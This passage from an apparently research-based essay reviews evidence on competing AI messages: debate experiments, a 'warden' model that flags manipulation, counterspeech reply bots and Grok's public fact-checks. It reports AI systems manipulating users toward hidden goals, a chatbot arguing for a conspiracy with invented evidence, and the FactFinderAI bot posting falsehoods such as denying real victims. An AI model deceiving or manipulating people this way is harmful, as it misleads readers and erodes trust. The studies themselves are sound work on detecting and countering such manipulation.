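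An opinion scale cannot separate these outcomes, because someone who has weighed the evidence and found it even will mark 50 out of 100, the same as someone who has given up. To show that messages cancel, researchers need four randomly assigned groups, who see the claim, the rebuttal, both or neither. The messages cancel if the people who saw both end up with the same opinions, on average, as the people who saw neither.

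We can show that people learned something only if the question has a known answer and they get it right more often after reading. Their confidence should also rise more when they are right than when they are wrong. If people gave up instead, they would answer "don't know" more often and believe both true and false statements less. In the ballots case, they might also stop checking the election office's website or stay at home.

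### Competing messages before AI

Political scientists studied this problem long before chatbots. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people competing arguments about limits on urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed how much the arguments influenced people, but they still had an effect. An argument's quality mattered more than how often people saw it, which is mildly encouraging for anyone facing bots that post the same weak claim thousands of times.

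Their later work, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), varied the timing of competing messages. Messages received together neutralised one another. When they came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the first message as they read it tended to stick with it instead.

On this evidence, a reply that appears under the rumour within minutes has a fair chance of cancelling its effect. A correction a week later may more than cancel that effect, but only until the operation posts again. Before an election, the last message people see has an advantage whether or not it is true.

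The conspiracy experiments described earlier contain something close to an AI version of this sequence. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after a chatbot argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second chatbot rebutted the first. Costello and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and it is more extreme than most. With the same standard version of GPT-4o, average belief rose by about 12 points and then fell by 15.4, ending slightly below where it started.

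Some of the second AI's effect may have come from speaking last and from the researchers' admission of the deception. No participant heard the honest AI before the dishonest one, which is the order prebunking would produce.

### Two AIs before a human judge

The closest tests come from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In one proposed method, called debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong about half the time.

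Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used this method on claims about COVID-19. Their 68 participants, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, judged claims as true or false in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Both groups improved after debates, although for the sceptics the advantage over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

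An opposing AI prevented much of the harm from false arguments, though the averages don't show this. When a lone AI argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49.3% of them still had it at the end. In debates, between 80% and 88% of people who started out right stayed right, depending on how confident they had been.

An honest AI also persuades fewer people when it has an opponent. Among people who started out wrong, 74.7% changed their minds when a lone AI argued for the right answer. In debates, that share was about 62% among the least confident and 33% among the most confident. A group that rebuts an influence operation should expect smaller effects than those in the one-sided experiments, because the operation can answer back.

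*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., October 2026) reports a test closer to the bystander's position, in which judges read a finished debate instead of questioning the debaters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three turns of up to 100 words about one of ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The study had 507 human participants across five conditions, and about half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic.

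Reading the debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consulting a single AI adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is large, but readers still got more than two in five answers wrong on questions where guessing would get about half right. When other participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, 58.4% were right, which is too uncertain to distinguish from guessing.

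People who read a debate and then discussed it in small groups were no more accurate afterward, with 63.0% accuracy before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The best result, 65.3%, came from combining people's separate votes and giving more weight to confident ones. An argument among readers below the two AIs' posts may therefore add little to what they would have concluded alone.

Some readers will ask another AI to decide who won. Carro and colleagues tried this too, and the results depended on the model. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A reader who relies on a weak model to judge a debate could end up worse off than if the model had never seen it.

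These debates were much fairer than a thread on X. Each side had the same model, the same number of turns and the same word limit, and the judges knew they had to decide. On X, an influence operation can post more often than its opponent at very little cost, and its readers may see only its half of the exchange. Every question in the debates also had a correct answer, whereas many political arguments are about what people value.

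Deliberative polls come closer to political disagreement. A sample of the public answers questions, reads and discusses balanced material, then answers the same questions again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared such polls with 4,088 conversations between people and language models. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions shrank after the polls but not after the AI conversations. The polls took far more time and involved other people, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that balanced text will bring opponents closer together.

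### Do readers give up?

No study seems to have tested directly whether competing AIs make people stop judging. The nearest evidence, from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), is about confidence. People predicted facts such as a stranger's income, then saw several AIs' answers and could revise their own. When a panel of three AIs agreed, average confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points, from a starting level of 3.7 to 3.9. When the AIs disagreed, it fell by about 0.2 points. That drop looks more like caution than giving up on judging, and some caution is healthy when advisers contradict each other.

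Caution is useful only if people apply it in the right places. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw separate AI assessments based on different kinds of input, such as images. Agreement between the assessments made them more likely to follow the advice, but seeing disagreement did not change their decisions, even though it was a clue that the AI might be wrong. This suggests that some readers of a thread will notice that the AIs disagree but respond no differently.

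The results of the debate experiments are more encouraging. In Carro and colleagues' study, 61.3% of people's answers were correct after they read a debate. Among the most confident answers, about 28% of the total, 75.0% were correct. Confidence would not have tracked accuracy this well if reading both sides had merely confused people.

Rahman and colleagues measured the same thing with the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes and is lower for better judgments. It was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than judging after hearing both AIs but better than judging after hearing one AI of unknown honesty.

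General warnings about AI may be more likely to cause indiscriminate doubt than an argument over a specific claim. *Echoes of Doubt* reports that people find news less believable after exposure to information about generative AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 274 participants an interactive lesson in which they played a language model in training. Afterwards, the odds that an AI would persuade them were 42% lower than for people who had watched a video on the history of AI.

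The drop appeared both when the AI was trying to extract money by any means and when it was asking for donations to Save the Children. Trained participants still distinguished between the two, however. Among participants whom the AI persuaded, the trained ones gave more to the charity and less to the malicious agent than the untrained ones did. A reply under a false post could have a similar side effect if it dwells on how many accounts are fake, since readers must also decide whether to trust the election office's account.

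### A private warning instead of a public rebuttal

A second AI can help a reader without debating the first. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a language model that follows a person's conversation with another AI and sends the person notes when it detects manipulation. The warden cannot block or alter anything, and the other AI never sees the notes.

The researchers recruited 120 people online and randomly gave some of them a warden. Each person made four decisions while chatting with an AI, which had a hidden goal in two of the conversations and gave honest help in the other two. The conversations lasted 9 to 11 turns. The manipulator was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was an older and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

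Without a warden, 65.4% of decisions matched the manipulator's hidden goal, compared with 30.4% with one. The first figure overstates how many people the AI manipulated, because it includes anyone who would have made the same choice without pressure. But people were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that the warden helped.

| Decision | What the manipulative AI wanted | Drop in its success with a warden (points) | Effect of the warden when the AI was honest |
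|---|---|---|---|
| Which fund to invest in | A fund with a high broker fee | 45 | Sometimes treated advice to maximise expected returns as manipulation |
| What a coding assistant may access | The person's whole home directory | 39 | People often offered narrower access instead |
| Which plan to pitch to a board | A bold plan that might pay less | 38 | Steered people towards the better plan |
| Whom to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 (could be chance) | Often mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |

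When the AI was honest, however, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. Some of this drop was harmless, as when people sent a coding assistant only the file it needed instead of giving it access to a folder. But in hiring and investment, the warden talked some people out of sound choices.

Whether a warden helps overall depends on how common manipulation is. The warden prevented 35 bad decisions per hundred conversations with a manipulative AI, and about 9 good decisions per hundred with an honest one. If the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, a warden does more good than harm only where at least a fifth of conversations are manipulative. That may be true of messages from strangers offering investments, but it is probably not true of everything a person reads in a day, so a warden for social media would need far fewer false alarms.

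The team also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a language model played the person making the decision. Wardens cut the manipulator's success from 34.7% to 12.3%, but the honest AI's success also fell, by 14.8 points. Even wardens no more capable than the model they were protecting cut the manipulator's success to 13.5%. The manipulator succeeded 23 points less often when warnings explained the problem than when they gave a fixed notice of risk. The simulated people followed warnings more closely than real people did, but the result is a reason to doubt that a bare "possible manipulation" label would achieve much.

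One difference between a private warning and a public rebuttal is that the warning can address a message's tactics or source instead of its claims. In one board pitch conversation, the warden pointed out that the other party was using guilt and peer pressure. The warden didn't need to know which plan was better to do this. Rebutting the Talarico video required facts that nobody had yet established, but an AI could have warned a viewer that the account was unfamiliar and the accusation unsourced. A private warning also stays out of the thread, so the operation has no reply to adapt to.

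But if 400 people read the rumour about the ballots and 10 have a warden, the other 390 see no reply to it. Those 10 must also let software read their conversations.

None of the four decisions was political, and the warden had a long conversation in which to notice growing pressure. A single post would give it much less evidence. An operator who knew that readers had wardens could also practice messages against one, which the study did not test. It is still unclear how much of the effect on people came from the advice and how much from being told that a security adviser was watching.

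### How many people see both sides?

Everything so far concerns readers who see both arguments, and they may be a tiny share of the population. Suppose a campaign reaches 20% of the public and moves each person it reaches by 4 points on a 100-point scale. The average shift across the public is 4 × 0.20 = 0.8 points. A rebuttal then reaches only 5% of the public and completely cancels the effect on those among them who saw the campaign.

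If the rebuttal's readers are a random sample of the public, only a fifth of them, or 1% of the public, saw the campaign. The rebuttal then removes 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 points and leaves 0.76. If all of its readers saw the campaign, it removes 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points and leaves 0.6.

| Rebuttal | Share of the public that sees both sides | Average shift that remains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.80 |
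| Fully effective, reaches a random 5% | 1% | 0.76 |
| Fully effective, reaches 5%, all of whom saw the campaign | 5% | 0.60 |
| Half as effective, reaches 15%, all of whom saw the campaign | 15% | 0.50 |

The arithmetic holds only if the campaign moves everyone it reaches equally, nobody hears the claim second-hand, and no effect fades. The rebuttal must also have no effect on people who had not seen the campaign, which is doubtful. In the random case, 4% of the public see the rebuttal but not the campaign. If seeing the claim in the rebuttal moved each of them 1 point towards it, that would add 0.04 points to the average and cancel the rebuttal's benefit.

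Where the rebuttal appears therefore matters a great deal. A reply under the false post mostly reaches people who have seen that post, although many will scroll on before reaching the reply. A post on the election office's account reaches its followers, who may never have seen the rumour. A random sample would also mostly miss the heaviest readers of an operation's posts, who in 2016 were a tiny share of Twitter users.

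The last row of the table fits the argument of *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, a December 2025 essay. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content does, but a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. On this view, a civic group with a limited budget would usually gain more by getting an adequate reply in front of the right people than by perfecting its wording.

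Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that even with widespread AI use, most people will keep consuming little political news and lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. This limits both influence operations and the people who respond to them. A campaign that reached a fifth of the public and moved each person by 4 points would be unusually successful, and most real operations would leave less damage to undo.

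They expect AI to matter more by making it easier for groups with few resources to produce content and monitor what others publish. Monitoring may be more useful than producing content to a small organisation that wants to argue back, because it could show which rumours are spreading and among whom. The organisation could then ignore the rumours that aren't spreading.

### When balanced AI changes what others publish

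In the reach example, everyone else's behaviour stays the same. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, October 2026) uses an economic model to examine how publishers and commentators would respond if people could get balanced summaries from an AI. It finds that the remaining content could become more polarised.

In the model, an event has one aspect that everybody values in the same way, *ω*₀, and two aspects that appeal to different audiences, *ω*₁ and *ω*₂. A consumer's payoff is

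*u* = *γω*₀ + cos(*t*)*ω*₁ + sin(*t*)*ω*₂

where *γ* is the weight on the shared aspect and *t* describes the consumer's own tastes. In an election story, the shared aspect might be whether the polling stations are open, and the others might be what the news means for each party's supporters. Every producer has limited space, so more material for one audience leaves less for everyone.

An unreliable AI has no effect. A moderately reliable one forces producers to lower their prices but does not attract their customers. Once the AI is reliable enough, people whose interests no producer matches well switch to it. Producers then have less reason to cover what everybody needs to know, so they devote more space to the interests of the audience that stayed. This shift grows as the AI improves, and is weaker where many producers compete or where people care more about what everybody needs to know.

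An extension of the model adds a more troubling incentive when the AI learns from what producers publish. Producers may cut back on broadly useful information, partly to make the AI a weaker competitor, even before they lose any customers.

Liu and Zhu offer a theory, with no data on whether producers behave this way. By "polarised" they mean that producers keep their existing positions and specialise more, without becoming more extreme. The model fits chatbots and search summaries that replace a visit to a news site better than it fits a bot replying under a post, which leaves the original in place. Liu and Zhu cite some evidence for its starting point, a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries cut clicks to other websites by 39.8%. If the rest of the theory holds, readers who switch to the AI get a balanced account, while those who stay with a partisan outlet find fewer of the basic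 facts there than before.

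## Do bots that reply uninvited do any good?

Bots that reply uninvited may do a little good for some readers, but the evidence is thin. In the first live test, hateful tweets got fewer likes per view after a bot replied to them, though the effect was clear only when tweets with small audiences were included. A later experiment tracked people who had posted hate and found that AI-written replies did not make them post less of it, while a stock warning did slightly better. Nearly all of this research concerns hateful posts by real people, so only part of it applies to influence operations.

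### How a reply bot works, and where it fails

A reply bot finds posts, decides which to answer, looks up evidence, drafts a reply, checks it and posts it. The best-documented example answered hateful tweets about Ukrainian refugees in Poland for almost four weeks in 2023. *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues, 2023) explains how the bot was built and how often it went wrong.

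Four times a day, the bot searched for Polish tweets containing words associated with Ukrainians and kept only those less than four hours old. It had to be quick because most tweets had received at least 80% of their eventual views within 12 hours. The search returned 61,507 tweets. It missed hateful tweets that didn't contain those words, and the bot could not read images.

To find hateful tweets to answer, the bot used a classifier trained on 632 hand-labelled tweets, which flagged 3,143 of the 61,507. In testing, everything it flagged was hateful, but it missed about a third of the hateful tweets. It did worse once it was live, partly because its training data did not cover a crisis over grain between Poland and Ukraine. Many Poles complained about the grain without expressing hatred, and the classifier flagged their tweets. Human reviewers judged that 238 of the 1,282 tweets for which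 the bot drafted a reply, almost a fifth, were not hateful.

**Looking up evidence.** The researchers gave the bot a library of 23 articles they had vetted, and it gave the language model the three closest matches. This kept out bad sources but left many subjects uncovered. A bot that searches the open web has more to choose from, but DiResta (2026), who built an AI notewriter, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that many websites obstruct bots. The bot may also find and repeat the claim it should rebut, as AI tools did with the accusation against Talarico.

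GPT-4 wrote replies of up to 200 characters for about five cents each, but drafts can need editing even when the model is given good evidence. *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini's answers to claims that mixed hate with falsehood, giving the model a relevant fact-check, a report from a campaigning organisation, or both. The 23 professionals who revised the drafts found only 40% adequate as they stood. One draft correctly reported that Barack Obama had voiced concerns about immigration, then praised immigrants' contributions. The editor cut the praise and added the year Obama had spoken. In *Debunking with Dialogue*, by Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević, three models' replies to conspiracy theories were often generic, repetitive or superficial. Drafts from newer models probably need less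 editing.

**Human review.** Human reviewers had 45 minutes to approve or reject each of the Polish bot's drafts, and they rejected 406 of the 1,282. Of those, 238 replied to tweets that were not hateful, 91 were little better than spam, 43 were off topic and 16 contained false or unverified statements. Another 15 cited an article that did not support the reply, and 3 were inappropriate, including one that defended Ukrainians as "our workforce". Among the drafts that replied to hateful tweets, reviewers rejected about one in six.

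Replacing the reviewers with automatic scores would be risky. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven versions of a reply-writing model by standard automatic measures and by human ratings. The two rankings had little in common, and they tended to be reversed when the raters could see the surrounding conversation. One of the versions that scored best on the automatic measures wrote toxic replies 9% of the time.

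Twitter's rules allowed automated accounts to oppose hate speech, and the Polish bot's profile said that it was a bot. Platforms have since had to handle far more automated text. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) reports that X spent 24 hours in July 2026 posting live updates on its campaign against chatbot spam. A bot that sends hundreds of similar replies to strangers looks much like the spam X is trying to remove, so its operator would probably need the platform's cooperation.

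### A bot that attacked its own side

In January 2025 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported on FactFinderAI, an automated account on X meant to support Israel's case in the Gaza war. It mostly replied to other people's posts. L'Orient Today's *When a pro-Israeli bot turns against its own* summarises what went wrong. When a pro-Israeli user praised the ethnic diversity of Israel's army, the bot misread the post and called Israeli soldiers "white settlers in apartheid Israel". It also urged Germany to recognise a Palestinian state and asked its 3,000 followers to show solidarity with Gaza, linking to a Palestinian aid organisation.

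Its worst error was to deny that an entire Israeli family had been killed in the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. This misled readers about real victims, while the other posts embarrassed the bot's own side. Middle East Eye's *Pro-Israel social media bot falters, shares pro-Palestine content* reports that FakeReporter, an Israeli disinformation watchdog, also found that the bot had given inaccurate information about the release of captives. The bot contradicted itself on the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, sometimes accusing the agency of ties to Hamas and sometimes praising it.

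In a post that Dawn quoted, Omer Benjakob, who wrote the Haaretz article, blamed a lack of "strong editorial guardrails". That fits the Polish experience, where the bot also misread posts and made false statements, but reviewers stopped many of those drafts before they were posted. It is less clear who should have been checking FactFinderAI. Haaretz linked it to activists associated with Act.il, an Israeli advocacy group, but Arab News' *Israeli-designed AI bot publishes pro-Palestinian messages* (2025) reports that Haaretz could not tell whether activists or the government ran it.

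### The Polish test: fewer likes, more replies

Podolak's team randomly chose which of the hateful tweets the bot would answer. Their final comparison was between 753 tweets that the bot answered and 729 that it did not. The bot had no followers, so its replies mainly reached people who were already reading the original author.

The researchers measured what they called engagement, which is the number of new likes divided by the number of new views:

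*engagement* = Δlikes / Δviews

They counted from shortly after the reply until six days after the experiment's last reply. They also measured how many replies per view each tweet received from other users, excluding the bot's own.

| Hateful tweets | Likes per 100 views without a bot reply | Likes per 100 views with one | Change in likes per view | Change in other users' replies per view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
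| Original tweets with at least 10 new views | 3.46 | 2.66 | −23% | +158% |
| Original tweets with at least 100 new views | 3.65 | 3.37 | −8% (could be chance) | +28% (could be chance) |
| Tweets replying to someone else, at least 10 new views | 3.31 | 3.62 | +8% (could be chance) | +387% |
| Tweets replying to someone else, at least 100 new views | 3.79 | 3.19 | −16% (could be chance) | +40% (could be chance) |

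The study's main result is the 23% drop in likes per view. A like is a public sign of approval, so a hateful tweet with fewer likes may look less popular to the next reader. But likes per view don't directly measure what people believe, since a reader can agree with a tweet without liking it, or hold back a like because somebody has just objected. They also don't measure whether the tweet's author went on to post more hate. The ratio could also fall because more people saw the tweet, though that doesn't seem to have happened here, since the typical tweet had slightly fewer views when the bot had replied.

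The drop was clear in only one of the four comparisons, and it shrank to 8% among original tweets with at least 100 new views. Podolak and colleagues suggest that popular tweets have so many replies that one more makes little difference. If so, this kind of bot is least effective on popular tweets, where its replies could reach the most people.

The two groups were also not quite comparable. Reviewers removed tweets that were not hateful from both groups, but they also removed tweets from the group that got replies when the model had drafted a bad reply. The drafts often went off topic when a tweet relied on a video, an image or a link, so the group with replies probably had fewer such tweets. If those tweets tend to attract more likes, part of the 23% difference came from the removals rather than the bot's replies.

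The increase in other users' replies is harder to interpret, because Podolak and colleagues did not establish whether the new replies supported or opposed the hateful tweet. They suspect that many came from the tweet's author or from people already following the discussion. The increase was 24% larger when the bot linked to a source, but links made no difference to likes. At least the extra discussion did not seem to bring the tweets more views.

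### A larger experiment that found possible harm

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, studied people who post hate rather than people who read it. In June and July 2024, they randomly assigned X users who had posted hateful content to five groups. One group received no reply, and each user in the other four received a single public reply that either appealed to their empathy or warned them about consequences such as damage to their reputation. People wrote half of the replies in advance as stock messages, and Llama-3 70B, an open-weight model, wrote the other half to fit each post.

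The replies came from accounts that researchers controlled and had made to look like ordinary people, with unisex English names and occasional posts about sunsets. The team then tracked the users for two weeks. The analysis covered 2,664 people.

| Reply | Users who deleted the hateful post | Hateful posts per user in the next two weeks | Change in the toxicity of a user's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
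| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Stock appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Stock warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| AI appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| AI warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Compared with no reply, the stock warning reduced hateful posts by about one per person. The AI's appeal to empathy made people 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete the original post, after adjusting for differences between accounts. The researchers found no other statistically significant differences from the group that got no reply, so the increases in toxicity could be due to chance.

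In this experiment, the evidence that tailored AI replies are worse than stock messages is stronger than the evidence that they are worse than no reply. People who got an AI warning made 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got a stock warning, and the AI's appeals to empathy led to more toxic posts than the stock appeals did.

Even that evidence is modest. Of the team's 18 main comparisons, four were statistically significant, all narrowly, and chance alone would produce about one. Bär and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised the tailored messages as machine-written and resented them. That is plausible, especially for expressions of empathy, but the team recorded only what people posted, not what they thought of the replies.

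An earlier experiment found almost the opposite about which strategy works. According to *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (2025), researchers replied to some of 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist content. Appeals to empathy led more users to delete their posts and reduced xenophobic posting over the next four weeks, while warnings and humour had no significant effect. Bär and colleagues based their stock messages on this work. They think X may have since become more hostile, so that people there face fewer repercussions for hateful posts.

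### Do the studies really disagree?

The title of Cima and colleagues' paper, published in July 2026, seems to contradict the finding that tailored AI replies backfire. Much of the contradiction arises because the two teams used "generic" differently. Bär's team used it for stock messages and called replies that AI wrote in response to the post "contextualised". Cima's team called those AI-written replies generic and used "contextualised" for replies that also drew on the earlier conversation, the community's habits or the poster's past comments. Cima's team did not test stock messages.

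Cima's team generated replies to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit, and 4,797 online workers rated a sample of the replies. Among other things, the workers rated how likely each reply was to persuade the toxic comment's author to return and behave more civilly. An ordinary model given the previous messages, with or without ten of the author's earlier comments, scored best, but only slightly above the baseline. Four of the six contextualised versions scored below the baseline, and all four used models given extra training on sets of earlier replies. Some of this training material came from Reddit and was toxic.

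These ratings measure how strangers expect a reply to affect someone else. The researchers didn't post the replies, so no toxic author could react to them. A reply that seems fair and thoughtful to a paid rater may seem to its recipient like a lecture from a stranger who has been reading their old comments. Agreement among the raters was also very low.

Different outcome measures could therefore explain much of the apparent disagreement. Podolak's team counted readers' likes, Bär's team tracked authors' later behaviour, and Cima's team collected predictions. The same reply could look persuasive, discourage a few readers from liking the post, and annoy the author into leaving the post up. A 2023 review, *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, had already concluded that findings about counterspeech depend heavily on the study's design and on what researchers measure.

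But the replies also differed. The Polish bot identified itself as a bot and mostly offered facts, often with a link. The accounts in Bär's experiment hid the AI's role and made moral appeals. No published experiment seems to have measured both readers' reactions and authors' behaviour for the same set of replies, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from what was measured.

### What bystanders make of a bot

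In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied bystanders directly. They built a copy of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu and recruited 52 people, mostly students, who cared about sensitive topics but usually kept quiet about them. Each participant read eight hateful posts, each followed by a reply written by GPT-5 and posted by "Civilbot", an account labelled as belonging to the platform.

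Participants found the bot moderately credible, at 3.33 out of 5, but rated the strength of its reasons at only 2.84. Many complained that it was formulaic or didn't engage with the poster's logic. Factual arguments did better than emotional ones, particularly in a friendly tone. One participant dismissed a bot's declaration of solidarity because it "is just a void machine". When a post expressed an opinion with little hostility, a rebuttal could seem excessive, and one person said it "really felt like attacking someone".

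On average, the bot made people only slightly more confident about challenging hate and slightly more willing to join in. In interviews, participants described four quite different reactions:

- A good reply gave some people an argument or example they could use themselves.
- A good reply also let others stay silent, because somebody had already objected. Many of them preferred to "like" the bot's reply.
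- A poor reply discouraged people who thought that if an AI could not answer the post, they couldn't either.
- A poor reply prompted more confident people to step in and correct it.

These reactions have opposite effects, which may be why the average effect was so small. The second does harm if a bot displaces people whose objections would have had more influence, though many of these participants would probably have said nothing anyway. The study cannot settle this because it had no group that saw a human reply. It also excluded people who endorsed hate speech, so its results are better evidence about encouraging quiet opponents of hate than about changing sympathisers' minds.

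*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one AI among human peers could make people's beliefs more accurate. Between October and December 2024, 1,265 people rated how much they believed political statements on subjects such as immigration and inflation. Each person in the control group then saw the views of three other participants. The other group saw two participants' views and a message from an AI, which tailored its argument to each person's likely news sources and preferred style. Everyone could then revise their ratings.

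People who read a single message from the AI, as they might in a public thread, moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 points in the control group. Participants knew that they might meet a bot, and 51% of those who met one said afterwards that they had.

The experiment also let people choose whom to follow. About 70% of those with an AI in their network followed it at least once. This is weak evidence that they preferred the AI, because participants had to follow three of the six accounts they were shown, so someone choosing at random would pick the AI half the time in any one round. More interestingly, people with an AI also chose human peers with more accurate beliefs. On a scale from 0 (perfectly accurate) to 4 (completely wrong), the peers they followed averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the control group. If this happened on a real platform, a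 bot's influence could outlast its message by changing whom people listen to.

However, the researchers told the AI in advance whether each statement was true. They replaced one fallible peer with a source that always had the right answer, and a well-informed person might have helped just as much. The experiment skipped the hardest parts of running a reply bot, which are deciding what is false and finding the evidence, and it included no one working against the AI.

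### From hateful people to coordinated accounts

Most of these experiments were meant to change people's behaviour, a goal that makes little sense when an influence operation runs the account. Bär's team even excluded likely bots. We can therefore learn almost nothing about bot networks from their findings on deletions and later posts.

The findings about readers carry over better. Someone who sees a false claim about ballots may not know or care whether a person or a program posted it, and a weak reply is likely to be equally unconvincing either way. But an operation can react in ways most individuals would not. One of Wang's participants thought people "usually won't argue with a robot", whereas an operator could easily have a hundred accounts argue with it. Podolak and colleagues warn that a well-known counterspeech account could attract trolls who make the harmful posts more visible.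 *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), which describes a newer system for writing such replies, also warns of amplification and backlash, and calls for human oversight.

Human oversight is hard to maintain at the scale of these campaigns. Doppelgänger made an estimated 150,000 quote-posts in three days. Drafting a reply to every one would cost roughly $7,200 at the Polish bot's price of about five cents each, and checking the drafts would take 2,500 hours at one minute per draft. The checking would be manageable if the bot answered only the few posts that are spreading.

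Real threads also mix people with fake accounts. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reports that a company studying online conversations about Georgia's race for governor classed as many as one in four replies on X as coming from inauthentic accounts in some periods, including debate week. Even then, a bot that answered every hostile reply would mostly be arguing with apparently genuine voters, some of whom would be expressing opinions that no fact-check could settle.

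For a predictable rumour, the bot may not need to write anything. An election office could prepare a few replies before polling day, have people check them carefully, and use software only to find posts that call for them. This would avoid most drafting errors and make review simpler, since reviewers would only have to judge whether the reply fits the post. Bär's experiment offers some support, because a stock warning did better than a tailored one, but it didn't include stock factual corrections. The approach would work for a rumour that polling stations have run out of ballots, provided the office confirmed that morning that they had not. It would have been little help against a surprise like the Talarico video.

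## Do AI fact-checks work better when readers ask for them or raters approve them?

When a reader asks an AI about a post, it usually answers within minutes, but few other people see the answer and nobody checks it first. A fact-check that needs raters' approval can appear under the post for everyone, with some assurance that people of different political views find it fair. But approval usually takes hours, and most checks submitted for it never appear. Approval works better for misleading posts that keep circulating and whose facts people can agree on. Neither method works well for a new partisan rumour.

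### Asking a chatbot in public

When a reader on X tags Grok under a post, Grok replies publicly in the thread. Perplexity, an AI search company, has an account that works the same way. Unlike bots that reply uninvited, these reply only when tagged, but the post's author and the other readers did not ask for the answer.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that people sent the two bots 1,555,275 fact-checking requests in English between February and September 2025. It takes this figure from the September 2026 version of a paper by Renault, Mosleh and colleagues. The February version, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), counted 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the bots.

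Wack and Warren also collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. The median answer arrived 59 seconds after the question. Some people tagged Grok to mock a post, and an AI model classified about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or not questions.

Grok can also reassure people who doubt something true. Of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. A voter who distrusts the election office's notice that polling stations are open could ask Grok and get confirmation. Community Notes can't do this because X's rules prevent notes saying that a post is accurate from appearing publicly. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in this sample.

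Few people see Grok's answers. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the first three months after Grok joined X in March 2025. The median answer got 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. People who wanted to verify a claim typically asked about six hours after the thread began, when many readers had already moved on. As a result, Grok's public answers often work more like private warnings than rebuttals.

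### How often is Grok right?

Researchers cite two figures for how often Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers, about 54% and about 58%, which come from different versions of the same paper by Renault's group. The February 2026 version, which Bobek and colleagues cite, used 100 posts. Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity did 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The September version used 188 posts rated by three hired professionals. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

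The professionals disagreed with one another almost as often as Grok disagreed with them, so its agreement rate of 57.9% does not mean it was wrong 42% of the time. Even an excellent fact-checker would have disagreed with them on many posts. The later figures suggest that Grok-3 was about as close to the professionals as they were to one another.

In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated. One called the claim true and the other called it false, so what a reader learned depended on which bot they asked.

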